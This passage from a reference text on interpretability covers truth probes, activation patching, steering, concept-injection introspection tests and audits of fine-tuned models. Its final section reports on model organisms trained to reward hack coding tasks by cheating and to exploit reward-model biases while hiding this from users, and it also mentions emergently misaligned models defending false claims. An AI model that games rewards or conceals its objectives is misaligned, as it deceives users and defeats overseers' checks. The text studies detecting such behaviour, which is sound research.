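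The best-known case in which a decoded state affected a model's predictions is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes to recover the positions of the pieces from its activations, and the successful ones were nonlinear. They also changed the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. Because of this intervention, Sion cites the work as evidence that such a model can acquire a structured representation of its environment. In a follow-up the same year, Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes also work if pieces are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. This labelling is closer to the model's own way of encoding the board. They could then change the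 model's predictions by adding vectors along the directions they had found.

Truth probes have given less clear results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many separate features, to compare the features that most affected a truth probe with those that most affected whether the model answered "True" or "False". Removing features in both groups changed the model's answer far more often than removing the same number found only in the probe group. Removing the probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's output, with a relative shift of 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared features. Even the shared features didn't control honesty, since removing them pushed answers towards "False" regardless of the truth.

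*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the internal pathways leading to a truth probe's score and to the model's output, and found a larger overlap between them. Removing the pathways that led to both cut the probe's score by 93% and changed the output in 67% of cases. Removing those that led only to the output changed the output every time and left the score almost untouched. So a truth probe's score can depend partly on the pathways that produce the answer, but not on others whose removal is enough to change it.

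Interventions that have no effect also need careful interpretation. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* tested two interventions on 25 prompts where the model was suppressing the true answer. Removing a linear probe's direction restored the true answer on none of them, while removing the direction for the false word restored it on 11. Because the second intervention worked on some of the same prompts, the failure of the first is evidence about the probe's direction. By contrast, *The Truth Was Never Gone* added its truth direction to the deceptive model's activations and made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. But the experiment pushed the activations the same way in every trial, although the true answer varied, so the paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish using a truth feature from leaning towards one particular answer.

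### Playing a scholar in 1500

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested what happens to a truth probe when a model plays a character with false beliefs. Models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) played a European scholar living in 1500. In character, they said that 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with a baseline of 3% to 6%. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

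These results suggest that the persona changed what the models believed. To test whether that change caused the change in their answers, Ghosh removed the truth directions. The persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%. Suppose a persona raises the share of falsehoods that a model calls true from 5% to 65%. Even the largest reduction would remove only about 8 of those 60 percentage points, leaving the share at about 57%.

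A probe at the position where the model generates its answer did little better. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Ghosh concludes that the persona produces some other feature at that position, which causes the answer. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute.

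These readings changed with the persona, whereas the phrase "the probe reads what the model believes" suggests a belief that stays the same while the model plays a part, as an actor's does. Perhaps the models represented the old falsehoods as true while in character, or perhaps the probes detected something else, such as what the current speaker would endorse. The phrase also suggests that the model uses the detected state as a belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein's Use criterion requires, but most of the persona's effect did not depend on what these probes detected. A reading that closely tracks the answers can still predict them very well.

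Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect in at least four model families but less certain about the mechanism, and used only linear probes. Removing one direction stops one probe from reading the information, but the same information may also exist in other directions or in a nonlinear form, and the model could be using it from there. The experiment is therefore evidence against the models using these directions to produce the answer, but it leaves open whether they used anything like a belief.

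An earlier study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), found that probe readings moved much less. It fine-tuned models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, to play historical figures, because their errors are known. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both statements are false, so comparing them separates what the character would say from what is true. After fine-tuning, the model asserted the character's false beliefs, but the probe scores for those beliefs barely moved towards the region for true statements. When a user challenged the model playing Darwin about the aether, it largely withdrew the claim while staying in character.

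The persona did affect the scores somewhat. Relative to their starting scores, its false beliefs scored higher than falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to tell these two groups apart. Its direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so "what this character would endorse" and "what is true" could be decoded separately. The endorsement direction is a natural candidate for the other feature needed to explain Ghosh's results, though this is a guess.

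Some kinds of training changed the probe's truth scores much more. Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow from fine-tuning a model on narrow, harmful data such as risky financial advice. In misaligned models, the probe gave higher truth scores to false claims that excused historical atrocities, and the models stood by their misaligned claims about half the time when challenged. In persona models, too, a statement's truth score predicted whether the model would defend it. The probe is therefore somewhat useful for measuring commitment beyond a single answer, but the evidence is again a correlation with later behaviour.

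Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. They also trained it on plain text and then applied it to chats. On Llama, the probe still ranked true statements above false ones in chats at deeper layers, but it did no better than chance at shallow ones. A probe's reading can therefore change because the format changed, as well as because the model represents something different.

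### When a probe finds nothing

Sion mainly tested whether a model that is about to choose one option also represents where the other would have led. Each problem described two branches, A and B, each a series of arbitrarily named states leading to a reward. The probe had to use the activation just before the answer to identify, from six candidates, the second state on the branch the model did not choose. The problems came in pairs that differed on the unchosen branch, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both problems. Random guessing would succeed on about 1 pair in 36 (0.028).

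Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success before opening the test data. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice, without any activations, scored 0.195. The probe had to beat four baselines but beat only one, so the preregistered hypothesis failed.

The failure would be evidence of absence only if the probe could have detected such a state had it been there, and follow-up work suggested that it couldn't. The probe gave each candidate name $c$ a score:

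$$s(c) = h^{\top} U V^{\top} e(c)$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and $e(c)$ is the model's input vector for the name. This vector is the same in every problem. With these fixed vectors, the probe could not reliably identify even states that were printed in the prompt and lay on the branch the model chose.

Sion then replaced $e(c)$ with the model's activation where the name appeared. In the best configuration, the new probe was right on about 69% of pairs. This success was no easier to interpret than the failure, because only two states were possible at the second step, one on each branch, so identifying the chosen state was enough to find the other by elimination. A control that did this got 82% of pairs right.

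A third version removed the shortcut. The unchosen branch split into two paths, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paths' roles were swapped between the two problems in each pair. The model's choice and its activations at both names were identical across the pair, so a decoder using only those would give the same answer to both problems and score exactly 50%. Before interpreting the result, Sion required the probe to pass tests on the chosen branch. It identified the first state from twelve candidates 89% of the time, and the continuing path from two candidates 76% of the time. For the unchosen branch, it was correct 52% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance.

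This null result is much more informative than the first, because the same probe had decoded comparable information about the branch the model chose. It is still exploratory and covers one model and one kind of probe. When the differing rules came earlier in the prompt, so that the activations at the names could also differ, the probe's accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 70%. The probe could therefore decode information about that branch under some conditions, but this does not show that the model had imagined following it.

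### Does the liar paradox rule out truth probes?

Jansma argues that no probe can capture truth, however good the training data. The counterexample is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, a correct probe must score it as true, which makes the sentence false. If it is false, a correct probe must score it as false, which makes the sentence true. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a complete definition of its own truth.

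Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps only a little. If "this sentence is not true" has the score $x$, it should also have the score $1 - x$, so $x = 1/2$. But "this sentence has truth score less than 0.5" is still paradoxical, because any score below 0.5 makes it true and any other score makes it false. When Jansma gave the Qwen probe paradoxical sentences of this kind, the scores varied widely, although the probe correctly handled the non-paradoxical "This sentence is written in English."

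The argument is sound, but it applies to any definable probe, linear or not, so it doesn't show that truth is represented by something more complicated than a direction. It also rules out only a probe that is right about every sentence. A real probe will assign the paradoxical sentence some number, say 0.3. The sentence is then true and the probe is wrong about it, but the probe's accuracy on statements about cities is unaffected.

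The paradox is even less of a problem for a probe meant to detect what a *model* represents as true. Such a probe is correct when its score matches the model's state, even if the model is mistaken. If the model represents the paradoxical sentence as true, the probe should label it "true". The sentence is then false and the model has a false belief, but there is no contradiction. The arithmetic errors are a more practical concern, since "five times seven is thirty-five" is not paradoxical. The model may not have represented the sentence as true at that point, or it may have done so in a direction that the probe missed. The probe's score is the same in both cases.

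## What do activation patching and steering show about an unaltered run?

A probe does not alter a run, so its score can show only what an activation correlates with. To find out what an activation does, researchers have to change it and compare the outputs, but changing it also changes the run they set out to explain.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the matching one from another run, and steering adds a chosen vector to an activation or removes one from it.

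### Patching one activation

Patching starts from two prompts of the same shape, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of". If each word is again one token, every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The researcher also needs a number that sums up the output. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit for "basketball" minus the logit for "golf", which is positive when the model prefers "basketball". The experiment takes three runs, shown here with invented numbers:

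1. In the *clean run*, the model processes the Jordan prompt and the researcher saves its activations. The logit difference is 4.
2. In the *corrupted run*, the model processes the Woods prompt. The logit difference is −2.
3. In the *patched run*, the model processes the Woods prompt again, but at layer 10 the researcher overwrites the activation at "Woods" with the saved one from "Jordan". The later layers compute the rest as usual. The logit difference is 2.5.

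The recovered effect compares the three:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Here, patching one activation closed three quarters of the gap between the prompts.

The fractions for different activations don't have to add up to 1, so 0.75 isn't this activation's share of the effect. Each layer adds to the residual stream, which means the activation at layer 11 of the same position contains nearly everything from layer 10, and patching it might give 0.8.

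The score also depends on the corrupted prompt. Both prompts ask for a sport, so comparing them reveals little about how the model represents that request, even though it needs the request to answer. The activations at "Jordan" and "Woods" also differ in much more than the sport, so researchers can narrow the patch to a single attention head's output, or to the component of an activation along certain directions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, which learns these directions by adjusting them until patching along them produces the outputs that the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

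The 0.75 comes from a run about Tiger Woods with an activation inserted from the Jordan run. It is still evidence about the Jordan run because the same later layers processed that activation there. This inference can be wrong for several reasons.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Causal tracing, the method that located the Eiffel Tower's city in GPT-J, is an early and influential form of patching. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) corrupted the subject's name with random noise and found that restoring the outputs of middle-layer MLPs at the name's last token strongly affected the model's answer. They concluded that these MLPs store facts. Editing the weights of one of them changed the model's answers as intended, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

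If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where tracing found the largest effect. Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found almost no relationship between the size of the tracing effect in a layer and the success of edits there, although the choice of layer did affect how well an edit worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had not found a large effect.

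Tracing shows that restoring a certain activation is enough to bring back an answer after noise has destroyed it. An edit shows that changing the weights in a certain layer is enough to override the old answer, and the change might do so wherever the old fact came from. Neither result implies the other, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the researcher has found the original standing disposition.

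### When removing an activation changes nothing

An output *counterfactually depends* on an activation if the output would have been different without that activation. Removing the activation tests for this dependence, but does not always show whether the activation was in use.

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, both copy "basketball" from "Jordan" to the last token, and a later layer gives the right answer as long as at least one copy arrives. Removing either head alone doesn't change the answer, because the other head's copy still arrives. By this test neither head matters, even though the answer depends on at least one of their copies.

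Restoring a head in the corrupted run gives a different impression from removing it in the clean run:

| What the later layer needs | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Remove A alone from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy | Answer comes back | Answer stays |
| Both copies | Answer stays wrong | Answer is lost |

A researcher who only restores will conclude that A matters in the first row and not in the second, and one who only removes will conclude the reverse, though both have measured correctly. Doing both tests reveals the difference, as does removing A and B together, but searching over combinations soon becomes impractical, since a hundred heads form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Grant and colleagues cite several studies in which redundant parts and combined effects were hard to enumerate.

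In self-repair, by contrast, the backup components do little until others are disabled. Wang and colleagues (2022) found an example in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy "Mary" into the answer. After the researchers disabled those heads, other heads took over much of the copying.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference and its backup B adds nothing. When the researcher removes A, B starts to add 2.5. The total falls by only 0.5, so A seems to contribute a sixth of what it actually does. Removing A while holding B at its value from the original run gives the full drop of 3. Gurnee and colleagues took a similar precaution when they held lens coordinates fixed while swapping the rest of an activation. To use this method, the researcher must either know which later components might compensate or freeze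 all of them, and freezing all of them limits the test to A's direct effect on the output.

### When a patch opens an idle pathway

Patching can also make an activation seem to do something it never did. For example, a tiny network might receive a number $x$, compute the three values $(x, 0, x)$, and output twice the second value plus the third. The second value is always zero, so the output is $x$. The first value isn't used to compute the output.

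Now suppose a researcher believes that the network represents $x$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, and tests this by patching. The clean input is 7 and the corrupted input is 3:

- The clean activation is $(7, 0, 7)$, and its component along the direction is $(3.5, 3.5, 0)$.
- The corrupted activation is $(3, 0, 3)$, and its component is $(1.5, 1.5, 0)$.
- Exchanging the second component for the first gives $(5, 2, 3)$.
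- The output is $2 \times 2 + 3 = 7$.

The patch recovers the full effect, a score of 1, but the network never computes its answer this way in an ordinary run. The chosen direction combines a value that correlates with the input but has no effect on the output with a second value that could affect the output but never varies in ordinary runs. Because the first value correlates with the input, patching along this direction changes the second value, which then changes the output. The third value, which alone determines the output in an ordinary run, stays at 3 throughout.

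Makelov and colleagues (2023) constructed cases of this kind. Researchers dispute how often they arise by accident, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a reply by Wu and colleagues on that point. The problem seems most likely to affect patches along directions chosen by a search, because the search favors any direction that produces the expected output, regardless of how it does so.

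The toy network could never produce the vector $(5, 2, 3)$ by itself. Grant and colleagues investigated how often interventions on real networks create such vectors, starting with a geometric argument. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. If a patch takes the first number from the point $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$, the result is $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. For nearly any shape of natural range, enough patches of this kind will eventually produce an activation outside it. They then measured three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, and found that all three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than a natural baseline. They also mention patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

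Grant and colleagues stress that none of this makes the experiments wrong. Moving an activation $h$ by $v$ is harmless if $v$ has no effect on the later layers, as when $Wv = 0$ for the next weight matrix $W$, so that $W(h + v) = Wh$. A displacement is "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a way the experiment doesn't test. Whether it does harm depends on the claim. The toy patch shows that the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ *can* control the output, and it misleads only someone who concludes that the network normally uses that direction.

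Keeping altered activations close to natural ones should reduce the risk. When training an alignment search on a 7-billion-parameter model, Grant and colleagues added a penalty for activations that strayed from the natural range. The patched activations moved closer to that range without any loss of accuracy. They call this an initial step. Distance from natural activations isn't enough to tell harmless displacements from harmful ones, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* notes that nobody knows which interventions in a real network succeeded for the right reason, so a method for identifying them can't be checked against known answers.

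Replacing the whole activation at "Woods" avoids unnatural mixtures within that vector, since the new vector comes from a real run. But the activations at different positions can still be unnatural together. Later layers receive one for "Tiger" at position 1 and one for Michael Jordan at position 2, a combination that no ordinary text would produce.

### Steering and ablation

Steering doesn't need a second run at the time of the experiment. The researcher chooses a vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, and at one or more layers replaces the activation $h$ with

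$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Researchers often obtain $v$ by subtracting the average activation on neutral texts from the average on texts about a concept. Ablating the direction $v$, as Ghosh did with the directions of truth probes, removes the activation's component along $v$. This is equivalent to steering with the $\alpha$ that makes that component zero.

If adding $v$ makes a model talk about basketball, then $v$ can move the output towards basketball, but the model may not have been using $v$ beforehand. Suppose a later MLP adds $\max(0, a - 8)$ to the logit for "basketball", where $a$ is the amount of $v$ in the activation. On ordinary text, $a$ lies between 0 and 4, so the MLP adds nothing. With $a = 3$, steering at strength $\alpha = 2$ also adds nothing, but steering at $\alpha = 10$ brings $a$ to 13 and adds 5. A researcher who tried only the higher strength would see a clear effect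 from a pathway that ordinary text never activates. An effect that appears only at large $\alpha$ is therefore weaker evidence about an unaltered run than one that appears while $a$ stays within its normal range.

Ablation can also move $a$ outside its natural range. If $a$ lies between 6 and 10 on every text, later layers may rely on it as a constant, and setting it to zero may damage the model for reasons unrelated to the concept. Setting $a$ to its average of 8 avoids this problem but removes only the variation in $a$, so it cannot show what the constant part was doing.

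Even steering at a strength found in unaltered runs doesn't show what sort of state the researcher has changed. Chalmers points out that a system could hold the same proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition, with very different results. A vector that makes a model write about a fire might make it represent that there is a fire, that it would like one, or only that fire is a good topic.

Steering effects also vary greatly between inputs. Tan and colleagues (2024), whose results *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises, tested vectors for many behaviours on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 14B chat models. On a significant portion of inputs, the vector produced the opposite of the intended change. This was partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even though the data used to build the vectors was balanced. Some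 behaviours were much easier to steer than others, and largely the same behaviours were easy in both models, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. The vectors transferred best to new instructions when the model already showed the behaviour without steering.

An average steering effect, like the average in the Jacobian lens, can therefore hide runs in which the effect is zero or reversed. A failure to steer is also inconclusive, because the vector may be poor, in which case the experiment shows little about the concept. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report that concepts that seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how the researcher extracts the vector.

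### Getting closer to the unaltered run

Interventions can still show causation, which probing alone cannot. If a researcher sets an activation and the output changes, the intervention caused the change. For example, when researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match. Ghosh's truth probes closely tracked a persona's answers, but removing the probes' directions showed that most of the persona's effect didn't depend on those directions.

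Interventions can be defended even if no single one reproduces the original run, because several tests with different weaknesses can support the same conclusion. Three of these tests directly address the problems above.

A matched natural patch replaces an activation with one from a real run on a similar prompt. Google DeepMind's team did this when it replaced an attention head's output with its output for an athlete in a different sport. The model does produce the inserted vector, and most of what the two prompts share stays the same.

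A dose curve shows how the output changes as the strength of an intervention varies in small steps. For the Jordan prompt, a researcher could move the activation from its own value towards the value for a tennis player. If the answer shifts steadily and small steps already have an effect, differences of ordinary size evidently matter. A sudden jump far from both starting points would look more like the MLP with the threshold of 8. Some natural mechanisms also switch abruptly, as Claude's activations did between two blended countries, so where the jump occurs is more informative than whether there is one. Repeating the steps with random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect is general disturbance.

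Necessity tests, such as Harding's Use test, remove the content from the run under study and check for the predicted change. Such a test can mislead, as the toy network shows. Removing the component along $(1, 1, 0)$ from the clean activation changes the output from 7 to 0, so the direction seems necessary. But the removal leaves $(3.5, -3.5, 7)$, and in ordinary runs the second value is always zero. The drop comes entirely from that unnatural value, since setting it back to zero restores the output to 7. A necessity test, like the patch itself, therefore needs a check that the altered activation stays within its natural range.

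If a result passes all three tests and the altered activations stay within their natural range, it is strong evidence that the model normally uses the content. Redundancy and self-repair could hide a contribution, so the tests are better at confirming use than at ruling it out. They also support claims about a type of run more firmly than claims about a single run, much as a drug trial can show that a medicine shortens colds without showing that it shortened a particular patient's cold.

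### Asking a model to notice a planted vector

Some researchers use steering to test whether models can report their own internal states. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the technique to "targeted digital neurosurgery". Because the experimenters introduce the state themselves, they know what is there, which they wouldn't know from simply asking the model about its thoughts.

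Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test, called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The "lightning" experiment by Gurnee and colleagues has a similar form. Lindsey asked Claude models whether they detected an injected "thought" and what it was about. To make a vector for capital letters, he subtracted activations on ordinary text from activations on text in capitals. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered. With this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported what appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials.

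Lindsey wanted to exclude reports that merely follow from steering. If an experimenter steers a model towards saying "love", it may begin a natural sentence such as "I am thinking about" and end it with "love" because of the steering, without recognising anything about its own state. The yes-or-no question helps because a vector for "love" does not obviously make "yes" more likely. To answer correctly, the model must apparently detect that something is unusual. Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, and that the rest of a report, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be made up.

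Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Neither model made a false report in the trials without injection, 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With injection, detecting a thought turned out to be much easier than naming it:

| | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of naming the concept at any layer |
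|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

These figures are averages over several strengths and exclude garbled and off-topic answers, which became more common as strength increased. For Llama, Lederman and Mahowald also kept only strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more, so its detection rate may be too high.

The wrong answers suggest how the models arrive at the right ones. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, though they should resemble the injected concept if the models could partly identify it. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, correct naming in Qwen fell dramatically. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd by an internal mechanism, but name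 the right concept only because the vector is still making them more likely to say it. On this account, a correct answer shows what the vector disposes the model to say, as in Lindsey's "love" case, and doesn't involve recognizing the concept.

Another experiment supports the separation between detection and naming. Before asking the question, the researchers inserted a concept word, such as "Bread", as if the model had said it. At one layer this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Without an injection, the inserted word still produced no false reports.

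### Could something simpler explain the detection?

The injected vector might just make a model more inclined to say yes. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with plain questions whose answer is obviously no. But when they kept the wording of the experiment and asked whether *another* model had received an injection, the model said yes as often at many layers as it had in the original test. Even at a layer and strength where the original test looked good, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection at layers like that one stayed above all of these rates, so Lederman and Mahowald still believe the effect is real. An unadjusted detection rate clearly overstates it, though.

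In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers injected a vector at one of ten positions and asked the model which one, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. All three models they tested scored above the 10% expected from guessing, including when the position labels were shuffled. A tendency to say yes, or to say a concept word such as "bread", would not help a model find the position. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers printed the concept word at the position instead of injecting its vector.

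A model that can locate an oddity may still have only a general sense for anomalies. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must be impossible to solve from the input alone and must require the model to represent its own representations. They found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activations from manipulations of the text. The apparent conflict between the two findings may arise because printing a single word is too mild an anomaly to notice. A model with a general sense for anomalies could detect tampering without representing how it differs from odd text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes another mechanism of this sort, "probability matching", in which a steered model finds its input surprising because the text no longer fits the altered activations.

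A model may also detect an injection without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied injections into its earlier context, although the logit lens showed signs of detection that faded in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about introspection raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, and false positives by only 0.6 percentage points. The mutual information between the planted concept and the one recovered from the model rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.2 for nine equally likely concepts. The result therefore carried some information about which concept was planted, beyond the fact that one was. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such designs don't clearly separate recognising a concept from being steered towards its name, and their explanation of correct naming would apply here too.

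Training makes detection far more reliable. Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 85%. Later work cited in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reached 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for naming new concepts. That paper takes this as support for its view that models have more introspective ability than they show by default. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could also have created the ability, just as a fink creates the disposition someone is testing for. Macar and colleagues have more direct evidence. They found that detection is strongest when a model plays the assistant character it acquired in later training, which suggests that ordinary training already brings out much of the ability.

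In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Derek Shiller reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He also examined how far models deny having mental states because of what they have learned to say about themselves, which would lower their scores regardless of what they can detect. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The results don't settle whether models introspect, partly because outsiders cannot inject vectors into the leading companies' own models, which are the strongest candidates. Shiller thinks it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

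One of Lindsey's own tests comes closer to ordinary use. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident, but when Lindsey injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether a word was its own, even when nobody has mentioned injected thoughts. The injection might instead have made "bread" seem less accidental by making it seem to fit the conversation better. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could replace the injected vector with activations from a run in which the model was about to say "bread", and compare their effect with that of activations from a run in which bread was only a topic.

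## Can activations on ordinary prompts reveal a trained-in tendency?

Patching and steering work on runs in which the model already does something that needs explaining. An auditor often has no such run, because the model has behaved well on every prompt so far. She wants to know whether training has given it a tendency to behave badly on other prompts. If that tendency affects the activations even when the model behaves well, she could find it without knowing what triggers the bad behaviour.

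How much a trace is worth depends on how often it turns up in models that lack the tendency. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(\text{not } D \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(A \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

where $D$ is the standing disposition and $A$ is the trace. Suppose the word "fake" appears in readouts from 90% of models that cheat. If it also appears in 45% of comparable models that don't cheat, finding it only doubles the odds that this model does. If it appears in 1% of them, finding it multiplies the odds by 90.

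This calculation doesn't require the model to be planning anything at the time. Activations can therefore be evidence of a trained-in tendency without showing that the model is about to act on it.

Finding no trace of a trained-in tendency is weak evidence that the model lacks one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that training a model to match the original model on ordinary text can push the words that would reveal the tendency far down its activation readouts.

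### Deception words in ordinary coding tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for such traces in two model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. One of them, from earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, had learned to reward hack, meaning that it got high scores on coding tasks by cheating. Its training gave four checkpoints to compare:

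| Checkpoint | Training so far | Deception words in the J-lens at "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Essentially none |
| After synthetic documents | Also made-up documents describing particular coding hacks | Substantial |
| After reinforcement learning | Also practice on coding tasks, where it learned to hack | Stronger |
| After safety training | Also training towards good behaviour in chats | Partly reduced |

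The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system and didn't mention tests, and the other half included a test the code had to pass. They then counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants appeared among the lens's top ten words in the middle layers. They took readings at the colon after "Assistant", at the word "I" when they forced the reply to begin with it, and over the first 20 tokens of the model's own reply. The signal was strongest at "I".

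One prompt asked for a program to check credit-card numbers. At the word "I", the baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other three checkpoints' readouts contained words such as "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "deliberately". On prompts unrelated to coding, no checkpoint gave any signal.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents "deceptive intent" as it commits to responding. "Intent" is a strong word, since the model was asked for a card checker and had no test to cheat on.

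### "Reward" and "bias" in a multiplication problem

Marks and colleagues had trained the other model organism to believe that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases. These supposedly included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to write answers that fit these biases and to hide from users that it was doing so.

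Gurnee and colleagues read the lens at the start of the trained model's replies to three kinds of prompt: neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", requests that touched on a bias, such as one for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds, slightly more often on the bias-related requests than on the others. Neither word appeared for a baseline model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

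The researchers call this a "standing representation" of the hidden objective. The phrase mixes the two readings that this reference separates. A disposition in the weights persists across prompts and puts similar content into the activations each time a reply begins. That content is occurrent, meaning present at that moment, though the model may not be using it.

### A plan, a self-description or an association?

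These readouts have at least three possible explanations. The model may be planning to deceive someone in this reply. It may have learned a description of itself as a system that cheats, which it retrieves when it starts responding as the assistant. Or training may have linked certain subjects with words about cheating, regardless of who is speaking.

Of these possibilities, a plan fits the results least well. "Reward" and "bias" were nearly as frequent on the multiplication problem as on the recipe, even though the model can't add chocolate to the answer, 391. The deception words were also strong on both kinds of coding prompt, including those with no test to cheat on. They were already present after training on the synthetic documents, when the model had read about hacks but had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning that taught it to use them. The model could still have been planning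 something that the researchers missed. But they didn't remove these words from the activations to see whether the replies changed, so the results don't show that the model was using this content.

A self-description fits more of the details. It would explain why the signal peaked at "I". Gurnee and colleagues suggest this peak may mean that the disposition is tied to the model's identity. In the model that pleases reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared next to "ai", "assistant" and "bot". Other studies show that fine-tuning can change how models describe themselves. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned models described themselves as more harmful without seeing any examples of their behaviour, and these descriptions moved back after further training realigned them.

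But a general belief such as "I am deceptive" ought to show up outside coding too, and in the reward-hacking model it didn't, so the self-description would have to be specific to coding. That is plausible, because *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the representations behind models' descriptions of their trained behaviour were domain-specific. It also found that a single steering vector could reproduce the effect.

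The case for mere association comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran 33 model organisms and the original models they were fine-tuned from on random web text, then decoded the average difference in activations at the first five tokens. The result often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model that had learned a preference for cats, the decoded words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the text had nothing to do with cats. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models.

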